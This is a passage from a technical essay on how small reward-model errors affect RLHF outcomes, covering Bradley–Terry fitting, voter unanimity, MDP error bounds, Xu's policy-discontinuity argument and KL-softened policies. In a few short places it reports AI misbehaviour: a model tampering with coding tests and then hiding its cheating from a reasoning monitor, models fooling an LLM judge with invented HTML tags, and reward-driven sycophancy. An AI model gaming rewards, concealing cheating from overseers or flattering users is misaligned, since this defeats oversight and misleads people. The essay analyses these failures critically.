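Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If it puts every pair of responses in the right order, then û = h(u) for some strictly increasing function h, and the highest-scoring response is also the best one. They therefore propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from each response separately whether it won its comparison, and uses the classifier's output as the score.

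Sun and colleagues compared the classifier with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs. The runs covered six base language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, three implementations of the reward model, four scenarios for the available annotations and five random seeds. They report that the results support the classifier.

Their theoretical guarantee requires very clean data. Suppose a model agrees with 99.75 per cent of annotations, and annotators are right at least 97.4 per cent of the time on all but 1 per cent of pairs. The theorem then guarantees only that the model orders 74 per cent of pairs correctly. Counting disagreements directly gives a better bound if an annotator's chance of being right depends only on the difference in utility and is never below one half. Annotators then disagree with the model at least half the time on pairs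 it misorders, so the share of misordered pairs is at most twice the rate of disagreement, or 0.5 per cent here. But if annotators were right only 73 per cent of the time, even a perfect model would disagree with them in 27 per cent of cases, and the bound would be 54 per cent.

An estimated utility function that ranks all the options correctly is enough to pick the best one, but many decisions also depend on the size of the differences between utilities. For example, if three responses have true utilities of 0, 6 and 10, the estimate û = u²/10 gives them scores of 0, 3.6 and 10, which preserves their order. But under û, a coin flip between the worst and best responses has an expected score of 5, which is higher than the middle response's 3.6. Under the true utilities, the coin flip is worse, with an expected utility of 5 compared to 6 for the middle response.

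The same scores mislead a decision-maker who weighs reward against a penalty. If switching from the middle response to the best one incurs a penalty of 5, the true gain of 4 doesn't justify the switch, but the gain of 6.4 under û appears to. The RLHF objective likewise subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A shortlist with a positive slack also depends on the differences between scores. The argument from order therefore applies to a system that generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, but not to penalised training.

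### People who almost obey the axioms

Fitting an expected utility function assumes that people obey the axioms of expected utility, and experiments show that they often don't. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) discusses a well-known experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which 82 per cent of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 83 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an expected utility function must rank both pairs the same way and cannot fit both majority choices.

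The violation may be small, though. Chambers and Echenique use a standard model of distorted probabilities to calculate that raising the 25 per cent chance to 27 per cent would reverse the second choice and remove the conflict. They show that if violations are small for all lotteries, some expected utility function is close to a utility function that represents the person's actual behaviour.

To measure the violation, let u(p) be the chance of the best prize (with the worst prize otherwise) that the person finds exactly as good as lottery p. Under expected utility, if we mix two lotteries, the value of the mixture is the weighted average of their values. The relaxed axiom allows it to differ from this average by less than ε, which here is the size of the violation rather than a slack. Now let ℓ(p) be the expected utility of p, calculated from the utilities of the individual prizes. We can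 build a lottery over k prizes with k − 1 mixtures, and each adds an error of less than ε, so

|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε.

For three prizes and ε = 0.02, the error is below 0.04. By the 2δ bound, someone who maximises ℓ loses less than 0.08 in u. A loss of 0.08 is equivalent to an 8 percentage point lower chance of getting the best prize instead of the worst.

The bound depends on which axiom the analyst relaxes. The independence axiom says that mixing two equally good lotteries with a third leaves them equally good. For an approximate version of this axiom, Chambers and Echenique prove a bound of k²ε, where k is now the total number of prizes. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.18 for three prizes and 1.28 for eight. The bound for eight prizes is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of utility.

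Similar results hold for choices over time. Exponential discounting requires that if $100 in one year is as good as $110 in two, then $100 now is as good as $110 in one year. Suppose a person's choices break rules like this, but changing the later payment by at most about 5 per cent would always make the two options equally good. Then some exponential discount function γᵗ is within about 5 per cent of the person's actual discount factor at every date.

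### When people disagree

Reward models usually combine judgements made by many people, or under several principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. There may then be no single u behind the data, but one would still expect û to respect unanimity by scoring one response above another when everyone prefers it. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study when fitted functions violate this condition. They treat each person or principle as a voter and fit û by minimising the total loss over all voters' comparisons, as Bradley–Terry training does.

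They start from a two-voter example by Ge and colleagues. Each response is a point (x₁, x₂) whose coordinates are features of the text, and û must be a weighted sum of the two features. The first voter's utility is x₁ + x₂ and the second's is −x₁. The first voter ranks the responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0) in that order, from best to worst, and the second ranks them in reverse.

Suppose the first voter has two thirds of the weight. Every comparison then has the same two-to-one split, so by symmetry the best fit has equal utility gaps between a and b and between b and c. Moving from b to a changes only x₁, while moving from c to b raises both features by 1. The gaps can therefore be equal only if x₂ has zero weight, and minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives û ≈ 0.47x₁.

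If we add a response c′ = (−η, 2η) for a tiny η > 0, both voters prefer it to c by η, but û gives it a lower score than c. Adding near-copies of a and b keeps the disputed comparisons in balance. To rank c′ above c, the weight on x₂ would have to exceed half the weight on x₁, which would noticeably worsen the fit to the disputed comparisons. Ranking c′ above c lowers the loss on that pair by only about η, so for small enough η the best fit still ranks c′ below c.

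In these data, the mistake lowers each voter's utility by only η. But a reward model also scores new responses, and the same function can fail badly on those. The response (100, −200) scores 47 points more than c, although it gives each voter 100 less utility. No positive weighting of the two voters' utilities could produce this û, because any such weighting gives x₂ a positive weight.

Disagreement among voters matters because it limits the score differences. If all voters agreed on every pair, making all the correct differences in û larger would lower the loss. When they disagree, a large difference on a disputed pair incurs a heavy loss from the voters who prefer the other response. Hollender and Kraiczy show that an explicit limit on the weights has the same effect even with one voter. Suppose the voter's utility is 0.1x₁ + x₂, the responses are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the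 squares of the two fitted weights must sum to 1. The voter prefers the third response to the second. The fit puts nearly all the weight on x₁, because this separates the first response widely from the other two, so it ranks the second response above the third.

A more flexible function doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree D, there is a dataset with D(D + 1) + 2 responses on which the best fit violates unanimity. One of the two voters has two thirds of the weight and cares only about x₁, and the other cares only about x₂. They disagree about every pair except one, in which both prefer (η, η) to (0, 0). Hollender and Kraiczy calculate the scores that would best fit the disputed comparisons, then place the responses so that the function −x₁ − x₂ produces these scores. There are enough responses that no other polynomial of degree D produces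 the same scores. For a small enough η, the best fit stays close to this function, so it ranks (η, η) below (0, 0).

The dataset has 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Because the dataset depends on the degree, the result doesn't show that polynomials of every degree would fail on a single dataset. If û could score each response independently and every voter compared every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit would respect unanimity on those responses. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove a similar impossibility for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a suitable limit on their weights.

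When the fitted function is a weighted sum of features, the choice of comparisons can restore unanimity. In the examples, some comparisons influence the fit more because they involve larger differences or because many comparisons point in the same direction. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealised dataset in which the differences between compared responses all have the same length and their directions are uniformly distributed. Under further assumptions, the fitted function respects unanimity for every pair of responses, including those outside the data. It can still contradict the majority, even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking.

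## Sequential decisions and language-model policies

When choices follow one another, a small error at each step can add up to a large loss. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward u(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The value of a policy π is the expected total reward it collects,

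V(π) = E[u(s₀, a₀) + γ·u(s₁, a₁) + γ²·u(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

### Errors that add up

Suppose û(s, a) is within δ of u(s, a) for every state and action. Whatever the policy, the error at step t changes its value by at most γᵗδ, so the errors at all steps together change it by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

We can treat each policy π as a single option with utility V(π). The error in V(π) is at most δ/(1 − γ) for every policy, so by the 2δ bound, a policy that is optimal for û loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). This is 200δ when γ = 0.99 and 2,000δ when γ = 0.999.

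The loss can be this large. Suppose the agent's first action commits it forever to one of two routines, with true rewards of 0.02 and 0 per step, and û assigns 0.01 per step to both. The error is only 0.01 per step, but the agent may pick the routine with no reward. With γ = 0.99, it then loses a total discounted reward of 2, which is 200 times the error.

The range of total reward also grows with the horizon. If u lies between 0 and 1 at every step, total discounted reward lies between 0 and 100, so a loss of 2 is 2 per cent of the range. A single choice with the same error can lose the same percentage. Long horizons do more damage when the true reward is rare and the error recurs. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for handing over a parcel, which ends the task, and 0 for driving around. If û gives 0.011 for each step of driving, then driving forever is worth 0.011/(1 − 0.99) = 1.1 under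 û, which is more than the 1 for delivering. A robot that maximises û therefore never delivers the parcel, and it loses the whole value of the task because of an error of about 1 per cent per step.

Adding 0.011 to the reward of every step until the task ends, including the delivery, would have the same effect. Adding a constant to the utility of every option doesn't change a single choice, but adding one to the reward of every step favours policies that keep the task going.

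### Approximate value functions

In large problems the agent usually has to approximate future rewards as well. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s onwards. A greedy policy uses an approximation V̂ and takes the action with the highest u(s, a) + γ·E[V̂(s′)], where s′ is the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if V̂ is within κ of V* in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

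2γκ/(1 − γ).

This is smaller by a factor of γ than an earlier bound by Bertsekas.

The proof starts from the state where the greedy policy loses the most value, L. The greedy action there scores at least as well as the optimal one under V̂, and V̂ is off by at most κ in the states that follow each action. Taking the greedy action once and then acting optimally therefore loses at most 2γκ. Because the agent keeps acting greedily, it loses at most a further γL from the next state onwards. So L ≤ 2γκ + γL, which rearranges to the bound. If the agent's rewards are also off by up to δ, the bound becomes (2γκ + 2δ)/(1 − γ).

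This formula is far too pessimistic for an agent that solves the approximate problem exactly. The optimal values under û are within δ/(1 − γ) of V*, so κ is 100δ when γ = 0.99. The formula then gives 20,000δ, while the direct argument gives 200δ. Singh and Yee's theorem has to cover the case where V̂ leads the agent into a new mistake at every step. A policy that is optimal for û is optimal for one consistent set of rewards, so the error enters the total only once per step.

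Anyone who needs to approximate V* doesn't know it, so they don't know κ either. Singh and Yee cite a result by Porteus that bounds κ. The bound requires recomputing each state's value once, as the highest u(s, a) + γ·E[V̂(s′)] over the available actions. If no value changes by more than c, then κ is at most c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, κ is at most 0.1 and the greedy policy loses at most 19.8.

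They also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward without coming close to success. Suppose an agent's only task is to reach a goal worth 1, which takes 20 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. Reaching the goal is worth only 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it has a regret of about 0.012.

The argument also works without discounting. Over a fixed number of steps T, the errors in the reward add up to at most Tδ, and the loss is at most 2Tδ. Mastin and Jaillet note that bounds similar to Singh and Yee's exist for such problems.

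### One score for a whole response

A language model also makes its choices in sequence. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). A response can run to thousands of tokens, which might suggest a loss of thousands of times δ.

In standard RLHF, errors don't add up over tokens, because the reward model scores only the complete response. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the usual set-up as a reward of zero at every token except the last, with γ equal or close to 1. When γ = 1, the total reward is û(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Choosing a policy then amounts to a single choice among responses for each prompt, and the loss is at most 2δ whether the response has 10 tokens or 10,000. If a learned reward scored each of 1,000 tokens separately, with an error of up to δ each time, the bound would be 2,000δ. An AI agent that received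 a separate learned reward after each of 50 actions could lose up to 100δ. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy also adds up over tokens, but developers compute it from known probabilities, so it doesn't introduce this kind of error.

A discount factor below 1 would fit this set-up badly. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response is multiplied by about 0.00004. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) objects to discounting on these grounds, since language-model rewards typically arrive only at the end of a response and are often all or nothing.

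### From rewards to policies

The bounds above concern value. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies how the optimal policy itself changes when the reward changes slightly. Xu argues that ties between actions explain much of the brittle behaviour of language models trained by reinforcement learning.

The analysis assumes compact sets of states and actions, continuous rewards, transition probabilities that vary continuously and γ < 1. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so that

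Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + γ·E[max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. Let Q̂ be the same function for û, and let D be the largest gap between Q and Q̂. The two maxima in the next state differ by at most D, so D ≤ δ + γD and therefore D ≤ δ/(1 − γ). In other words, the optimal action values are Lipschitz continuous in the reward with constant 1/(1 − γ).

In each state, the optimal actions maximise Q(s, ·), and Q̂ is uniformly close to Q. By Berge's theorem, the set of optimal actions is therefore upper hemicontinuous in the reward, though a small change in the reward can make some optimal actions suboptimal.

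For a language model, the vocabulary and the set of possible texts are finite, so compactness and continuity hold automatically. If γ = 1 and the only reward is a score for the complete response, Q(s, a) is the highest score among the responses that begin with the text s followed by the token a. Changing every score by at most δ changes that maximum by at most δ, so the constant is 1, and the constant 1/(1 − γ), which is undefined when γ = 1, is not needed.

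### How a tie produces a jump

Suppose two actions, a₁ and a₂, are both optimal in a state s₀, and a rule for picking optimal policies selects a₁. Xu constructs rewards arbitrarily close to u for which the rule must select a₂.

Changing a reward directly can affect the values of many earlier states, so Xu starts from the action values instead. Raise Q(s₀, a₂) by a small amount η and leave the other optimal actions in s₀ as they were. (If actions form a continuum, the increase has to fade out gradually around a₂ to keep the function continuous.) Now a₂ is the only optimal action in s₀. The equation for Q, turned round, gives the reward that produces the new values Q̂:

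û(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ·E[max Q̂(s′, b)].

If a₁ and a₂ were both worth 10 and η = 0.001, a₂ is now worth 10.001, and so is being in s₀. If γ = 0.99, an action that leads to s₀ for certain would gain 0.00099 in value, so its reward has to fall by that much to keep its value the same. Xu shows that no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)η. The tighter bound η also holds, because the two terms in the formula can only rise and one is subtracted from the other. As η goes to zero, the rewards converge to u, but the selected action is a₂ for every η > 0 and a₁ in the limit.

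Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If m actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 1/m, raising the value of one by η moves all the probability to that action. Xu measures the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. This distance is (m − 1)/m, or 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.99 for a hundred, however small η is. Any other way of dividing the probability also allows a jump of at least 0.5, because at least one tied action has a probability of no more than 0.5, and raising its value moves all the probability to it.

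A reward model that scores only complete responses can produce the same jump. Adding η to the score of every response that passes through a₂ makes a₂ the only optimal token at that point.

If each state has a single optimal action under u, the optimal policy varies continuously at u, by the same argument as for any unique best option. Xu's theorem also assumes that every reward function close to u has a single optimal action in every state. With finitely many states and actions, this follows from uniqueness under u, because each optimal action is better than the others by a positive margin and so stays optimal under small changes. With a continuous range of actions, the assumption can't hold. Cutting off the peak of Q(s, ·) just below its maximum creates a tie among all the actions near the peak, and by the formula above some reward function close to u has exactly these action values. So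 the theorem as Xu states it never applies where the optimal action has other actions arbitrarily close to it, even though uniqueness under u is enough for continuity there too.

### Whether the jump does harm

The two actions in Xu's construction were equally good under the original reward, so switching between them does not reduce that reward. Suppose there are finitely many tokens and texts, and let g be the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of the best tokens and that of the next best. If only complete responses receive scores and 2δ < g, every token that is optimal under û is also optimal under u. The policy may change completely, but its regret under u is zero.

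A jump is harmful only if the original reward leaves out something that matters. Suppose a model can reason in English or in French, and it gets a score of 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the language, so adding a bonus of a millionth for French would switch every optimal response to French. That is bad for a user who can't read French, but the original reward didn't take the user's language into account.

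Xu formalises this by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. If, in a state the policy reaches, some action is optimal for the training reward and does better on the missing part than the policy's usual behaviour, then the policy is not optimal for the true reward. The result is correct but does not depend on a discontinuity. When the missing part is worth 0.5 to the user, the training reward has a large error, and the 2δ bound would lead one to expect a poor policy. The discontinuity adds only that an arbitrarily small influence can decide which of the tied behaviours users get.

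Xu stresses that success-or-failure rewards produce a great many ties. Every response that ends in the correct answer gets the same score, regardless of its length or whether its reasoning is sound or invented afterwards. Nearly every first token is also optimal, because a model that could write any text could still reach the right answer after almost any opening. This holds when the discount factor γ is 1. In Xu's own formal model γ is below 1, so a longer correct response is worth less than a shorter one. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer is worth 0.37 if it takes 100 tokens and 0.14 if it takes 200. Xu's remark that short and long solutions are equally good therefore contradicts the model's assumptions.

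Designers can also use ties deliberately. Xu discusses a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses a requested length. Among correct responses, which would otherwise tie, the one closest to the requested length scores highest. A wrong answer of exactly the requested length scores 0, so it scores higher than a correct one only if the correct one misses by more than 3,333 tokens. Models trained this way learned to control the length of their reasoning and, at equal length, solved more problems than a baseline with a hard token limit.

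Learned reward models seldom produce exact ties because their scores are real numbers with many decimal places, so they may give different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls models that do this oversensitive and reports that many popular reward models are highly oversensitive. In its theoretical model, the true utility has only two levels and the score adds random noise, so training a policy on the score rewards differences between equally good responses. Grouping the scores into clusters, which restores ties, led to better policies, although the training experiments used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and one algorithm. This improvement suggests that ties themselves are not the main danger.

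Xu's claim that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its scale is true of exact ties, but when one option is slightly ahead, changing each option's utility by less than half the lead can't alter the choice.

### The evidence from training runs

Much of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason raised its accuracy on maths problems from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction about matters such as format and length fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. The reward didn't cover those instructions, so the drop fits the account of an incomplete reward. It isn't evidence of a jump between tied optima, because a model that solves 28 per cent of problems is far from an optimum.

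In another case, OpenAI researchers trained a model that cheated on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. They then added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The model cheated less often, but when it did, its written reasoning usually showed no sign of it. Xu presents this as an illustration of the discontinuity but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. A penalty aimed at the model's existing strategy may be a large change in reward, which can change which policy is best even if no policies were tied for best beforehand.

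Xu also ran a direct test, on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters that handles images as well as text. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), and a separate reward model scored the responses in each class. Xu trained three versions:

- Model-1 was the baseline.
- Model-2 had the same prompts in the same proportions, but a slightly modified safety reward model.
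- Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data lacked about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Xu then compared the models on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution. The small change to one of the three reward models led to what Xu calls significant and widespread shifts, and removing the 200 prompts also made a large difference. Xu doesn't quantify either effect in the text.

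To apply the theory to several reward models, Xu assumes that the system acts on a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the state and add up to 1. If a reward model with a weight of 0.3 changes by at most δ, the average changes by at most 0.3δ, so everything proved for a single reward also applies to the average. But this requires the weights to stay fixed. Removing prompts changes only what the system learns from, not the three reward models, so the theorem doesn't cover the comparison between Model-1 and Model-3.

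The comparison with Model-2 is closer to the theory, but Xu doesn't report the average or maximum change in the safety scores. A seemingly slight modification could change some scores a lot, and a large shift in behaviour would then be ordinary sensitivity to a different objective. Scoring Model-2's responses with the original reward models would help to settle this. If the modification only moved the model from one tied behaviour to another, Model-2 should score about as well as Model-1. A clearly lower score would mean that the change in reward was large enough to matter on its own. Training several models with smaller and smaller modifications would be even more informative, because a jump between tied policies stays the same size as the modification shrinks.

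Chance is another possible explanation. Xu reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much two copies of Model-1 would differ if they were trained on the same data and rewards with different random seeds. Xu does say that random sampling during training causes drift and variation between runs. *S2T-RLHF* gives a reason to expect considerable variation, because the same final score affects every token's update and makes the updates highly variable. Training can also push a policy in a particular direction when the reward contains no useful information. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that with spurious rewards, the common practice of clipping updates introduces a bias that makes a model's outputs more confident and less varied.

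The theorems also describe optimal policies, and there is little reason to think these models were optimal. Xu trained for one epoch, with a penalty of strength τ = 0.001 for moving away from the reference policy. The discontinuity theorem concerns reward maximisation without such a penalty, so the penalty alone makes the theorem inapplicable to these runs. The benchmarks also lie outside the training distribution, so some of the shifts may come from how the network generalises to prompts that no reward model scored during training.

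Xu acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that the theory still lacks a systematic quantitative test. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the three training runs or a reply to the paper.

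## Randomised choice and restored continuity

A small error in û can abruptly change the best choice, because a maximiser gives all the probability to the option with the top score, however narrow its lead. If a policy instead only makes higher-scoring options more likely, small errors in û change its probabilities only slightly, but it sometimes picks options with lower scores.

### The softened maximum

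Start from a reference policy that picks option x with probability π_ref(x), and fix a temperature τ > 0. The softened policy π̂ picks x with probability

π̂(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(û(x)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(x)·exp(û(x)/τ) over all options. Each lead of τ in score multiplies an option's odds against a rival by e, about 2.7.

Suppose the health authority starts with equal probabilities for the five clinic sites and sets τ = 1. With the true utilities, it picks A with probability 45 per cent, B with 37, C with 17, D with 0.8 and E with 0.015. If the survey estimates A's utility at 9.8 and B's at 10 but is right about the other sites, a maximiser switches from A to B. Under the softened policy, A and B only swap their probabilities of 45 and 37 per cent. At τ = 0.1, the swapped probabilities would be 88 and 12 per cent, which is much closer to the maximiser's complete switch.

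The same policy solves the optimisation problem used in RLHF. The Kullback–Leibler penalty in that problem is τ times the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) under a policy π. The formula for π̂ can be rearranged as

û(x) = τ·log Z + τ·log(π̂(x)/π_ref(x)).

Subtracting τ·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) from both sides and averaging over π gives

E[û] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(π ‖ π̂).

The left-hand side is the RLHF objective. On the right, τ·log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence from π̂ is zero when π = π̂ and positive otherwise. So π̂ is the unique best policy for this objective.

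If π_ref gives each of n options the same probability, KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals log n − H(π), where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(x). Maximising the objective then means maximising E[û] + τ·H(π). This is entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable.

### How far the probabilities can move

Now compare the softened policies for u and û, with the same π_ref and τ. If û is within δ of u everywhere, each term exp(û(x)/τ) differs from exp(u(x)/τ) by a factor of at most exp(δ/τ), and so does the sum Z. Each option's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most

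exp(2δ/τ).

The spread of the error can replace 2δ here, as it can in the bound on regret, because adding a constant to every score leaves π̂ unchanged.

A bound on total variation distance limits how much probability can move altogether. Let e(x) = û(x) − u(x), and add this error gradually, in proportion to a number t that rises from 0 to 1. At each stage, the probability π(x) of option x changes at the rate π(x)·[e(x) − ē]/τ, where ē is the average error under the current policy. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, so it grows at a rate of at most half the average of |e(x) − ē|, divided by τ. For errors between −δ and δ, that average is at most δ. The total variation distance between the two policies is therefore at most

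δ/(2τ).

The exact worst case is tanh(δ/(2τ)), which is almost the same when δ is much smaller than τ and never reaches 1.

Xu proves the corresponding bound for sequential decisions with entropy regularisation. In the equation for the action values Q, the maximum over next actions becomes τ·log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/τ), where the sum is over the actions b. If no Q changes by more than D, each term changes by a factor of at most exp(D/τ), so this softened maximum also changes by at most D. The bound on the change in Q is therefore the same as without softening, δ/(1 − γ). Applying the bound for a single choice to these action values gives a total variation distance in each state of at most

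δ/(2τ(1 − γ)).

Xu only informally discusses the penalty for leaving a reference policy, but the proof also applies to it. The reference probabilities enter the sum as fixed weights, so the softened maximum still changes by at most D.

The bound applies to one state at a time, so two policies that differ by 0.01 in every state could produce different histories almost every time over 1,000 steps. But if a language model's whole response gets a single score, the distribution of responses moves by at most δ/(2τ), whatever their length.

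### What happens to ties

Options with the same score keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference policy, because exp(û(x)/τ) is the same for all of them. If there are finitely many options and each has positive reference probability, π̂ tends to the reference policy restricted to the options that maximise û as τ goes to zero. The penalty therefore breaks ties in favour of familiar behaviour, and Xu also gives it this role.

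At τ = 0.001, the one-millionth bonus that switched every optimal maths response from English to French multiplies the odds of French by only 1.001. But at this temperature, which Xu's training runs used, the bound δ/(2τ) reaches 1 when scores change by 0.002. Continuity alone therefore gives no useful guarantee for a reward model whose scores change by more than that.

Keeping the reference odds also preserves bad behaviour that the reward doesn't distinguish from good behaviour. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and a checking program accepts only these two answers. Lowering τ moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones, but a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong at every temperature, so the right answer approaches 80 per cent and the wrong one 20 per cent.

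*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this prediction on a network with about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 multiplication problems. The network was small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer exactly. Before training, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8 per cent of the accepted probability on each problem. After training, they made up 2.5 per cent when each accepted wrong answer counted for only one problem, and 16.0 per cent (standard error 5 points) when the same wrong answer counted for all 64. With the learning rate tripled, the share in the second case rose by 60 percentage points.

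These departures from the formula occur because all the problems share the network's parameters, so rewarding an answer to one problem also changes its probability on others. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect of sharing a wrong answer across problems disappeared. The formula describes the best policy for the objective, but gradient training may arrive at a different one.

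### The price of softening

Let x* be a best option under u. To bound the utility lost by the softened policy, compare it with a policy that always picks x*. That policy has a divergence of log(1/π_ref(x*)) from the reference policy. Since π̂ maximises expected score minus penalty, and the penalty is never negative, its expected score is at least

û(x*) − τ·log(1/π_ref(x*)).

Replacing û with u costs at most δ on each side of the comparison. The expected true utility of π̂ therefore falls short of the maximum by at most

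2δ + τ·log(1/π_ref(x*)).

The first term is the usual loss from approximation, and the second is the loss from softening. Suppose there are 1,000 options with equal reference probabilities and utilities between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, which gives the first three bounds below. The last column gives the actual loss if the utilities are evenly spaced and û has no error.

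| Temperature τ | Factor exp(2δ/τ) | Total variation bound δ/(2τ) | Bound on loss | Actual loss, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.0095 |
| 0.001 | 485 million | 5 | 0.027 | 0.0006 |

At τ = 0.1, the error can move at most 5 per cent of the probability, but the policy may lose up to 0.71 out of a total utility range of 1. At τ = 0.001, the bound on loss is close to the 0.02 bound for an exact maximiser, but the stability bounds are useless because they are looser than limits that always hold. Total variation can never exceed 1, and an option with a probability of 0.001 can't become more than 1,000 times as likely.

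To guarantee that no more than 5 per cent of the probability moves, the analyst needs τ = 10δ, which raises the bound on loss from 2δ to 71δ. When the options' utilities are evenly spaced, the actual loss is much smaller than the bound, because many options are nearly as good as the best. The actual loss is larger when one option is well ahead of many similar ones. If the best option leads 999 tied options by 0.54, the softened policy at τ = 0.1 picks it only 18 per cent of the time and loses 0.44 on average.

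The logarithm looks alarming for texts, since a reference policy might produce any particular 300-token answer with a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰. At τ = 0.1, the second term would then be 30. But the comparison policy can spread its probability over all near-optimal answers, in proportion to π_ref. If p is the total reference probability of N(u, ε), the loss is at most

ε + 2δ + τ·log(1/p).

If 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers are within 0.1 of the best, this is 0.56 + 2δ. Softening loses little utility when the reference policy already produces good answers fairly often, even if it almost never produces the best one.

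Keeping choices stable sacrifices more reward in long tasks. Applying the same comparison at every step bounds the loss of discounted reward by (2δ + τ·log n)/(1 − γ) for n equally likely actions. With 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001 per step, keeping the total variation in each state below 0.05 requires τ = 1. The bound on the loss is then about 230. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the analyst can guarantee that the choices are stable but not how much reward they earn.

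### Continuous but still bad

A softened policy gives positive probability to every option that the reference policy might pick, including the worst. In the clinic example, site E has a regret of 8, and at τ = 1 the authority would still build there about once in 6,600 decisions. That may be tolerable for a single clinic, but a language model that gave bad answers at the same rate would give about 150 of them in a million prompts. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that training can't reduce this probability without doing worse on reward minus penalty, because the softened policy already maximises that objective.

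Small errors can also have large effects when they all favour the same trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with exp(û/τ) among the reference policy's responses. Suppose all responses are equally good, but 10 per cent flatter the user and the reward model scores these 0.1 higher. The softened policy then flatters 23 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 94 per cent of the time at τ = 0.02. The share of flattering responses changes smoothly with the bonus and the temperature, but a small bonus can still make most responses flattering.

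A large error at even one option can overwhelm the penalty. If 1,000 options are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, overstating the utility of one by 1 raises its probability from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent when τ = 0.1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the penalty can fail altogether when errors are heavy-tailed.

### Penalties when the reward model is wrong

Developers have a reason, independent of continuity, to use the penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. If û is accurate there and poor elsewhere, staying close to the reference policy limits û's error on the options the policy chooses.

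Recent experiments give mixed results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version, a small language model with access to the correct solution judged each answer. In the other, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

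| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, model judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion, model judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| 0.5 billion, fixed rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion, fixed rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving problems when it trained on the judge's scores. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the collapse, but accuracy stayed 17 points lower than with the same penalty and the fixed rule. With the more reliable reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. The smaller model's results are averages over three random seeds.

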